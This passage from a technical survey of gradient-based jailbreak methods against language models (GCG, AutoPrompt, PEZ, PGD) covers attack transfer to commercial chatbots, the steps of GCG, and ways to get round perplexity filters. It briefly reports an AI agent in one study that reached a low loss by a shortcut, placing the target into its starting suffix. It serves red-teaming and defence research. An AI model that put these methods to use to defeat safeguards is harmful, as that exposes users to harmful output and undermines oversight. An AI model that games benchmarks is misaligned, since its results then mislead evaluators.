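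They took 100 prompts that people had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion and made ten pictures from each. PEZ, GCG and a random search that swapped tokens without gradients each had 3,000 steps to find a prompt that CLIP rated as similar to a given picture. They kept the best prompt from each run and used it to make new pictures.

PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than those from GCG or random search, and were also closer in meaning to the original prompts. PEZ came a close third on the CLIP score, behind GCG and AutoDAN, a method that builds a prompt one token at a time. The CLIP score is the better measure of optimisation because all the methods were optimising it. But PEZ got a score close to GCG's with far less computation, whereas on Vicuna it had produced none of the target strings and GCG had produced most of them.

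Most of the prompts PEZ tried were much worse than its best one. Williams and colleagues describe PEZ as swinging widely around good prompts, while GCG and random search found a good prompt within about 25 steps and then barely improved. PEZ's result therefore depends on keeping the best prompt it tried.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the contrast with attacks on chat models could come from the models or from the shape of the loss. One plausible reason is that each token in an image prompt can help on its own. For a picture of a smiling goblin covered in branches, PEZ's prompt included "orc", "smiling" and "tree", and each could raise the similarity score without the others. Getting a chat model to produce a target string may require a combination of tokens, so one wrong token can stop the others from working.

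This comparison shows that PEZ can find good text under suitable conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because CLIP is also much smaller than a chat model and has no refusal training.

### How much each cause can explain

The change of task explains the most. GBDA fooled a GPT-2 news classifier on most texts, but it got another GPT-2 to produce under 1% of the target three-token strings, even with no refusals or chat marker involved. The starting text and the method of choosing tokens also changed, so the size of the task's effect is uncertain, but the failure didn't require a large model.

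Refusal training explains much of the difference between chat models on harmful requests, as the results for Zephyr and R2D2 suggest. It can't explain the failures on GPT-2, or the poor results of PEZ and GBDA in *Claudini*, where the targets were random tokens that no model had learned to refuse.

Model size has the weakest evidence of the possible causes, but it can't be ruled out. In *Claudini*, PEZ did much better on Gemma-2-2B than on the larger Llama-2-7B, but the two models also differ in vocabulary and training, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A direct test would run PEZ and GBDA on a single model family without refusal training, such as Pythia, using the same random target strings and number of steps at every size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

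## Why does an embedding that works on one model fail on another?

An attacker who keeps a soft prompt as vectors avoids the projection gap, but the vectors rarely work on any other model. Some models can't accept them because their embeddings have a different length. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, uses 2,048 numbers for each embedding, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models use 4,096. Even when the lengths match, each model learns its own embedding table, so the 17th number in one model's embeddings doesn't correspond to the 17th in another's. The models may also have different vocabularies, so a token in one table may be missing from the other.

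Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, measured the effect on a harmless task, completing facts such as "Dante was born in". They trained soft prompts on seven small models that all use 768 numbers per embedding, and tried each prompt unchanged on the other six. They also used AutoPrompt to find five-token text prompts for the same task. These are the accuracies for prompts made on BERT:

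| Model tested | Soft prompt from BERT | Text prompt from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| DistilBERT | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| RoBERTa | 2.3% | 32.3% |
| BART | 1.2% | 29.0% |
| T5 | 4.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 | 0.01% | 4.7% |

Text prompts also lost accuracy on other models, but soft prompts scored below 5% on every model unrelated to the one they came from. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.9%. Soft prompts scored higher only when one model was a compressed copy of the other. A soft prompt from DistilRoBERTa, for example, scored 41.0% on RoBERTa, close to the 46.2% scored by RoBERTa's own. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that the compressed models started training with the original models' embeddings. Converting BERT's soft prompts to their nearest tokens didn't help, because accuracy then fell to 1.2% on BERT itself.

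### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference between text and vectors with a deliberately simple model. A network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(x), a vector of *H* numbers, and outputs a weighted sum of those numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network uses a different representation and different weights, related to those of the first by an invertible matrix *Q*:

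φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

If an attacker changes the input, both outputs must change by the same amount, because the networks agree on all inputs. Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output rises by w · δ, but the second network's output becomes

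f̃ = w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ)

The attack has the same effect on both networks only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that both networks use the same weights.

For example, the first network might represent an input as (2, 1) and use the weights (1, 0), so its output is 2. The second network represents the same input with the numbers in the opposite order, (1, 2), and uses the weights (0, 1), so its output is also 2. Adding (3, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 5 but leaves the second at 2. If the attacker instead finds an input that the first network represents as (5, 1), the second represents it as (1, 5), and both outputs are 5.

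For a small change to the embeddings, the later layers of a language model behave approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient in the role of *w*. Soft prompts can change the embeddings by a large amount, for which this approximation may be poor, so the argument is only a guide to what they do.

### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

The size of the loss depends on *Q*. Gupta and colleagues work it out for a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the attacker can add a vector of limited length, the most effective choice points in the same direction as *w*. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is then

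R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so *R* is close to zero. Its average size is

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, this comes to √(2/(π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.01247, so the effect on the second network is about 1.2% of the original. Half the time, this small effect lowers the output that the attacker wanted to raise. To match the original effect, the attacker would typically have to make the added vector about 80 times as long and get its sign right.

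A much larger carry-over is possible but extremely unlikely. For any share *t* between 0 and 1,

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For a 10% effect, *t* is 0.1 and the bound is 2 exp(−20.475), or about 2.6 in a billion. This bound includes effects in the wrong direction.

### How far real models fit the assumption

Two real models don't compute exactly the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ by more than a random rotation. Related models may also differ less randomly. A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so we can check whether two embedding tables could be rotated copies of each other by comparing the angles between the same pairs of tokens in each.

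*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the angles between token embeddings, 20,000 tokens at a time, in three model families. In most cases the angles in one model correlated strongly with those in another model of the same family, even though the embeddings had different lengths. The exceptions were the Gemma 2 models and the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models. Those Llama models have separate input and output embedding tables, and only the output tables matched well, whereas a soft prompt enters on the input side.

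Where the angles do match, someone with both models can estimate how to convert vectors from one to the other. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the output tables of two models, using 100,000 shared tokens. They used the map to convert steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Converted vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion-parameter model in similar ways to its own steering vectors. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which a small trained network converts soft prompts from one model's space to another's. Both methods need access to the inside of the target model, and an attacker with that access could instead optimise a new soft prompt on it.

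### Soft prompts on eight language models

Gupta and colleagues also tested unconverted soft prompts as attacks. They chose eight models and grouped them by embedding length, so that each could accept the others' vectors:

| Numbers per embedding | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B |
| 4,096 | an 8B Llama 3 model, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B |
| 5,120 | Llama-2-13B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Nemo |

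For each model, they optimised 80 vectors, placed in front of the user's request, to make harmful target replies more likely across many requests. They then put the same vectors in front of new requests, on that model and on the others in its group, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They measured the average loss per token on the target replies. They also had GPT-4.1-mini rate from 1 to 5 how much real help each reply gave with the harmful request, and compared the ratings with those for the same model without the attack.

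The soft prompts almost never made another model's replies more harmful. Their strength on the original model varied a great deal between seeds. Gupta and colleagues count this as a limit on their conclusions, since a prompt that barely works on the original model can't be expected to work on another. But the prompts that worked well on the original model also failed on the others.

For comparison, the researchers cite the earlier success of text suffixes against commercial chatbots, but that work involved different models and a different measure of success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using vectors. Their experiment with image classifiers is better controlled. They trained ten copies of one network, differing only in the random seed, and attacked either the raw image or the numbers inside a chosen layer. Changes to the image worked about as well on the other copies as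 on the attacked ones, but changes to an internal layer mostly failed on the other copies, even when optimised on up to seven networks at once. Only changes to the earliest layer they tried worked to some extent on other copies, possibly because the copies had not yet diverged much by that layer.

### Models with a common ancestor

If misaligned representations are the obstacle, soft prompts should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. Gupta and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saving a copy every 200 steps, up to 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the new model as on the one they were optimised on.

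To measure alignment, the researchers fed the same 100 passages of web text to each pair of models and compared the internal vectors in two ways. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same passage. They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model arranges the 100 passages relative to one another and is unaffected by rotation.

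| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Developed independently | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some independent pairs therefore arranged the passages almost identically while their vectors pointed in unrelated directions. This matches the two-network argument and suggests that, for a soft prompt to transfer, two models need the same orientation as well as a similar arrangement. However, neither score has been proven to predict transfer, and fine-tuned copies resemble each other in many other ways.

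Some harmless soft prompts do partly transfer between separately released models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained prompts of one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images, find objects in pictures. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the prompts raised its average score from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, about 17% of the way to the 14.7 they reached on the original model. They improved the newer model's scores on 13 of 20 datasets and lowered them on the other 7.

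On the newer model, the raw vectors also did better than a text version of the soft prompt on 18 of the 20 datasets. The text came from descriptions that the original model wrote with the soft prompt active. Text is therefore not always the better way to move a prompt between models, because it has to carry the useful information, and this text had already lost some of it on the original model.

### Images that work on only one model

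Carlini and colleagues had adjusted the pixels of images to break every image-reading chat model they attacked. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such images also work on other models. They used more than 40 open models, most of which connect an image encoder to a language model through a small network.

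Optimising an image against one model always produced a successful attack in under 500 steps, but the image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising a single image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Each of these images worked on all eight models but still failed on models outside the group.

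Attacks transferred from one model to another only when the two were near-copies. In one test, four models began with identical weights and three of them trained on additional data. An image made for the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Another test took an image made for a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of that model. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Optimising an attack against eight near-copies of a target usually brought the score on the target close to its maximum, but this method failed completely when the target's training included an extra stage that adjusted only the connecting network.

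These failures are puzzling because all the models take pixels as input, and adversarial images do transfer between classifiers. The two-network argument implies that they would transfer here too if the models computed the same function on every image. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models don't, because each connecting network places images in its own region of the language model's input space. An image then acts like a soft prompt to the language model.

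Two findings support this. No two models represented the same pictures similarly just after the connecting network, although models with the same language model became similar again by the last layer. The attack did transfer between models when it optimised the vectors leaving the connecting network instead of the pixels.

Text attacks on the same kind of model also transferred, though unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on two image-reading models at a time, without showing them any image, and tried the suffixes on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and suffixes seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model.

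### Text suffixes on commercial chatbots

A text suffix doesn't depend on any one model's embedding coordinates, because each model looks the tokens up in its own table. This also lets an attacker optimise one suffix on several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG, their token-search algorithm. If the models have the same tokenizer, entry 5,001 of the one-hot gradient refers to the same token in each, so the attacker can add the gradients together. Zou and colleagues note that this doesn't work for attacks in embedding space, because the coordinates of different models don't correspond.

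They optimised suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, in one case adding two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried them on 388 new harmful requests to the commercial chatbots of 2023:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
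| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, the attacker gets several tries per request, and an attack on PaLM-2 counted as a success if at least one of eight replies was harmful. Longer optimisation didn't always help. In one run, success on the commercial models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, even though the loss on the open models kept improving, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specific to the open models.

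Zou and colleagues also point out that Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, later found support for this idea. They trained open models to imitate other models' replies to harmless requests. After this training, the open models represented text more like the models they imitated, and attacks made for the open models worked better on the imitated ones.

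### How reliable is text transfer?

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On average, suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco did not increase harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B, all of which were trained on preferences between replies. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

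The suffixes transferred poorly partly because they were weak even on the models they were optimised on. Those optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports more successful transfer. Among 50 suffixes made on Llama 2, the best broke 92% of harmful requests on that model, and the set also included suffixes that broke 86% on Mistral, 56% on Vicuna and 50% on GPT-3.5. These results are compatible with those of Meade and colleagues, who averaged over three suffixes instead of picking the best of 50. Suffixes that transfer well exist, but a single run of GCG often doesn't find one. An improved attack, which adds a term to the loss that targets refusal, broke 36% of requests on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o.

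Similarity between models also affects whether text prompts transfer. Angell and colleagues tried 10,329 adversarial prompts, built from 33 known strategies, on 20 open models. A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented text similarly. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Their similarity measure checks whether prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, so rotating one model's representations wouldn't affect it. Text prompts can therefore transfer between models that arrange text similarly but use different coordinates, while soft prompts fail between such models.

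In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activations to find out why some suffixes transfer and others don't. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four chat models. For each model, they also computed a refusal direction, the average internal vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Suffixes that moved a request further against this direction were more likely to work on other requests and other models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 also worked better on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to attack, than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

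Fine-tuned copies are again a special case. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which text attacks would also work on models fine-tuned from it. Classifiers using vectors from about the 15th layer onwards were correct about 75% of the time or more, even for a fine-tuned model left out of their training.

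## How does searching over tokens directly get round the problem?

GCG, which found the suffixes that worked on several commercial chatbots, searches only among real tokens. It uses the model's gradient to choose which replacement tokens to test, then runs the model on the resulting text. There is no projection gap because no optimised vector has to be converted to tokens at the end. The attacker can type any low-loss prompt the search finds, provided the tokenizer splits the typed text into the same tokens again.

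Researchers developed the parts of this method between 2017 and 2023, mostly for purposes other than attacking chat models.

### Estimating every swap from one gradient

A 20-token suffix for a model with 32,000 tokens has 20 × 31,999 = 639,980 possible single-token swaps. Testing each one exactly takes a forward pass. HotFlip, the oldest method in this line, estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass. If a position holds token *u*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding, then replacing *u* with token *v* should change the loss by about

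L(v) − L(u) ≈ (E_v − E_u) · g

Multiplying *g* by the embedding matrix gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at once. The result equals the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector.

*HotFlip* applied the idea to the characters of news items. Its search kept the ten most promising sequences of changes and recomputed the gradient after each change, but it ranked the changes by their estimated effect rather than by the exact loss. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it made a small classifier assign a wrong topic, with at least 90% confidence, to more than 90% of the items.

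The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the current token to the new one. In the three-token example, where the loss is (x − 1)² + 100(y − 0.4)², suppose the prompt currently holds A, at (1, 0). The loss there is 16 and the gradient is (0, −80).

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated new loss | True new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, at (3, 0.4) | −32 | −16 | 4 |
| A to C, at (1, 2) | −160 | −144 | 256 |

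Both estimates are negative, which is impossible for this loss, and they also rank the two tokens in the wrong order. C lies exactly in the downhill direction from A, but much too far along it. The loss falls to zero at *y* = 0.4, then climbs to 256 by *y* = 2.

A search that uses only the estimate moves to C. The gradient there is (0, 320), which gives an estimated change in loss of −640 for going back to A and −512 for moving to B, so the search returns to A and alternates between A and C forever. A search that runs the model on both B and C finds a loss of 4 for B and 256 for C, and chooses B.

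### Adding an exact check

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short sequence of tokens that would mislead a model on any input. At each position, they used the gradient to make a linear estimate of how each possible token would change the loss. They shortlisted the most promising tokens, then compared these by their true loss on a batch of examples. Placing three words found this way in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried moving the embeddings by gradient descent and projecting them back to tokens, but the search based on the linear estimate converged faster.

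*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two stages to write useful prompts. The researchers wanted to find out what BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words, had already learned, without training them further. Each step of the search shortlists *k* tokens for one position, runs the model once with each, and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most probable. With a prompt found this way, RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

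The exact check can correct the estimate only for tokens on the shortlist. If the shortlist in the three-token example held only one token, it would be C, and the search would never test B. ARCA improves the shortlist by averaging gradients computed at several randomly chosen tokens, because an estimate made at a single token is less accurate for tokens farther from it.

Averaging the gradients over all three tokens in the example shows the effect. The gradients at A, B and C are (0, −80), (4, 0) and (0, 320), so their average is about (1.3, 80). The dot product of this average with each token's embedding gives scores of 1.3 for A, 36 for B and 161 for C, where lower is better. A and B are still in the wrong order, but C now comes last, so a shortlist of two tokens includes B.

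For fixed target outputs, Jones and colleagues attribute all of ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt to this averaging. In their test with the names of US senators, ARCA's average success rate was 14 percentage points higher than AutoPrompt's on GPT-2 and 8 points higher on GPT-J.

ARCA can also search for the prompt and output together, for example to find a French prompt that the model continues in English. A gradient is a poor guide to the output tokens because it reflects only how a token affects the ones after it, not how probable the token itself is, so the gradient of the log-probability is zero for the last output token. ARCA computes these probabilities exactly with a forward pass. It found prompts that produced such language switches, while AutoPrompt found none.

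### One step of GCG

GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It is "greedy" because each step takes the best option tested at that moment, and a "coordinate" here is a position in the suffix. With the settings that Zou and colleagues published, and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 2, one step works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the current suffix. This gives an estimated score for every token at each of the 20 positions, or 640,000 scores.
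2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens that promise the largest fall in the loss. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps by repeatedly choosing a position at random and then one of its 256 tokens at random. Each swap produces a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute their true losses.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

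A run of 500 steps tests 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates and computes 500 gradients. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives a matching count of 513,000 model evaluations, or 2 × (256,000 + 500), for an attack on two models at once.

Each step tests a tenth of the shortlisted swaps and less than 0.1% of all possible ones. The gradient only has to put some useful tokens among the top 256, which is 0.8% of the vocabulary, even if it doesn't identify the best one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the exact check unchanged. Prediction errors can put worse swaps among the candidates, but they can't change how those swaps score in the final comparison.

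In the three-token example, PEZ never reached B because it follows the gradient without comparing alternatives. GCG can jump from A to B because it doesn't need a downhill path between them.

### Searching all the positions at once

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all the positions. They gave both methods 512 candidates per step and found a large difference:

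| Result | AutoPrompt, Vicuna-7B | GCG, Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt, Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Loss on strings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Requests, one suffix each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| 25 requests, shared suffix | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| 100 new requests, same shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

A made-up example shows why the number of positions could matter so much. Suppose only 2 of the 20 positions currently have any swap that would lower the loss, and 5% of the shortlisted tokens at those positions would do so. AutoPrompt works on one of these positions in only one step out of ten, so the other nine steps achieve nothing. Each GCG candidate has a 0.5% chance of being a useful swap, so a set of 512 candidates has about a 92% chance of including at least one.

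The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG was widest for exact strings because every token has to be right. If the losses are averages per token, AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical probability of 61% per token, and GCG's loss of 0.1 to about 90%. The probability of producing a whole 16-token string is then about 0.03% for AutoPrompt and 20% for GCG. On harmful requests, where any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on Vicuna.

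On Llama 2, GCG did better with one suffix shared by 25 requests than with a separate suffix for each. Extra computation may be part of the reason. The search for a shared suffix adds requests gradually and tests every candidate on all the requests added so far, so a step can take up to 25 times as much computation.

These are the methods side by side:

| Method | Where it computes the gradient | Exact check of candidates | Positions covered in one step |
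|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, 2017 | Current text | No | All |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2019 | Current text | Yes | All, from left to right |
| AutoPrompt, 2020 | Current text | Yes | One |
| ARCA, 2023 | Several random tokens | Yes | One |
| GCG, 2023 | Current text | Yes | All |

GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt isn't specific to harmful requests. In the random-token test in *Claudini*, GCG's average loss was 4.43, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt and 8.23 for the method of Wallace and colleagues. ARCA did worse than GCG on average but beat it on both Gemma models. Zou and colleagues had suggested combining ARCA's averaging with GCG's search over all positions.

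### How much the gradient contributes

If an attack uses the exact check to make the final choice, random swaps might work as well as swaps chosen by the gradient. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's equal-compute comparison of 14 methods, HotFlip, which follows the gradient without an exact check, came last by a statistically significant margin. PAL, a variant of GCG with slightly different sampling, had the best average rank, about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked close to GCG.

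RAL's rank shows that a search can do well by testing random swaps exactly. But comparing PAL with RAL is a fairer test of the gradient, because the gradient is the only difference between them. The gap between their ranks is about 2, more than the 1.48 that Ben-Tov and Sharif required for statistical significance. So the gradient helps, but a search with only the exact check does far better than one with only the gradient.

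The gradient may matter more for harder targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif used ordinary affirmative openings as targets, which a model is already fairly likely to produce. With the random targets in *Claudini*, the four gradient-free methods had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, far higher than GCG's. Those four didn't include RAL, and the budget was a third as large, so the two results don't contradict each other.

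Researchers have also improved the way GCG uses the gradient. GCG scores a swap by multiplying how well it lines up with the downhill direction by how far it moves the embedding, as *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out. A token five units away with a cosine of 0.3 therefore scores 1.5 times the length of the gradient, while a perfectly aligned token one unit away scores only 1 times that length, although the estimate is more trustworthy over the shorter distance. *TAO-Attack* gives more weight to direction. In *Claudini*, which tested this change without the method's other features, it lowered the average loss from GCG's 4.43 to 3.26 and did better on all five models. It wouldn't fix the three-token example, because C is perfectly aligned but too far away.

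### What the search still misses

GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck where only changing two tokens at once would help. Suppose the best two-token prompt is "Los Angeles" and the search has reached "New York", which works moderately well. Changing either token alone gives "Los York" or "New Angeles", and both might be much worse. GCG can still leave "New York", because it takes the best candidate it has tested even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix, but the next step may well bring it back.

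*Claudini* provides evidence that GCG misses good solutions. The attacker had 15 tokens with which to elicit ten random ones, which leaves room for an instruction to repeat the target. Yet GCG's average loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 7.62, equivalent to a probability of about 0.05% per target token. An AI agent in the same study put the target into the starting suffix and reached a loss of 0.04 on that model. The researchers excluded this result from their main comparison because the agent had found a shortcut rather than a better search method. The result still shows that good solutions existed and that GCG, which started from different suffixes, didn't find them.

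Better settings partly make up for GCG's weaker results. Its average loss over the five models fell from 4.43 to 3.26 after 100 rounds of automatic tuning. Adding momentum, which blends each gradient with those of earlier steps, also helped in both equal-compute studies.

The search also takes a lot of computation. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed two implementations of GCG with the original settings on Gemma-3-12B, using a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their own took about 60 minutes per suffix and a popular older one took about 149 minutes, and both reached nearly the same loss. At those speeds, finding a separate suffix for each of 100 requests takes between four and ten days. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image classifier. Defenders who want to train a model on fresh attacks have to run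 the same slow search.

### Unnatural text and perplexity filters

Nothing in GCG's loss rewards readable text. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes contained fragments that roughly asked the model to restate the request, but most of the text was gibberish. A defender can look for this with a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

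log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100. The filter rejects any prompt above a chosen threshold.

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly written harmful requests, so that readable requests would pass. They then tested GCG suffixes on five open chat models. The filter caught every attack on four of them and 99% on the fifth. A second version, which measured perplexity separately in each stretch of ten tokens, caught them all. It also detects a short burst of gibberish inside a long readable passage, which the first version can miss.

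The filter also blocks harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the basic version blocked an average of 6.3% and the ten-token version 8.9%. With Vicuna as the language model, they blocked 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a filter that discards prompts, and suggest using it to select prompts for further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

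L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity

With α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the basic filter, but few passed the ten-token one, and larger values of α made the attack useless. The length of the suffix mattered as well:

| Suffix length, α = 0.1 | Attack success without the filter | Passed the ten-token filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

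The two rates can't simply be multiplied, because the suffixes that pass the filter may not be the ones that work. Jain and colleagues contrast this result with attacks on images, where they expect an optimiser to satisfy both terms easily. They attribute the difference partly to the weak text optimisers available in 2023, so better optimisers could weaken the defence.

### Judges, model size and newer models

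The success rate of a GCG attack also depends on who decides what counts as a success. Many studies use a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any reply without one as a success, even if the reply is nonsense. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this check with the verdicts of GPT-4o, which judged whether each reply was actually harmful. They attacked three open models using general harmful requests from Zou and colleagues' collection and a second set of harmful coding requests:

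| Model | General requests, phrase check | General requests, GPT-4o | Coding requests, phrase check | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% | not usable | 12.3% |

The phrase check gave rates 17 to 31 percentage points higher throughout. It didn't work for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning rarely contains the listed phrases.

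Tan and colleagues conclude that success falls as models grow, and suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces. However, their results don't isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from three developers, had different safety training, and only the largest was a reasoning model. The attack also tested only 20,000 candidates (100 at each of 200 steps), less than 8% of the number in an original GCG run. A full-length attack might have succeeded more often against GPT-OSS-20B.

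They also tried to stop GCG from getting stuck by sometimes accepting a candidate that wasn't the best. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate on general requests from 68.7% to 73.6%, as measured by the phrase check. GPT-4o's verdicts showed no clear improvement, so a researcher who used only the phrase check might have reported that the change improved the attack.

GCG needs a model's weights, so outside researchers can run it directly only on open models. The newest model in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison is a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, which Google released in 2026. The published ranks show how GCG compares with other methods on these models, but not how often it breaks them.

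Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how well a suffix optimised for one harmful request to Gemma-3-12B worked on 100 others. They kept the search algorithm fixed, using GCG with momentum, and changed one other feature at a time. Changing the loss function brought no consistent gain. Replacing the usual affirmative opening with a reply from a copy of the model with its refusals removed raised the median score by more than half. The highest scores, all above 60%, came from placing the request in a long handwritten template, but most of that success came from the template rather than the optimised tokens.

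## How was continuous optimisation made to yield working text?

Token search works, but each step takes hundreds of forward passes. A continuous method can update every position after a single backward pass, so it would need much less compute if its result still worked after conversion to tokens. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues built a continuous attack that produced working text about as often as GCG. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD), after the standard attack on image classifiers. Like GBDA, it optimises mixtures of tokens.

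### Gradient descent on the simplex

At each position of the suffix, PGD holds a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights at a position can't be negative and must sum to one. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the model on the mixtures and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight.
2. Multiply the gradient by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.
3. Move the weights at each position to the nearest point on the simplex.
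4. If the weights at a position are still spread too evenly, concentrate them.
5. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on that text, and save the text if its loss is the lowest so far.

At the end, PGD returns the saved text and discards the mixtures.

After step 2, the weights usually don't sum to one, and some may be negative. Step 3 subtracts the same number ψ from every weight and replaces any negative result with zero:

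p_j = max(s_j − ψ, 0)

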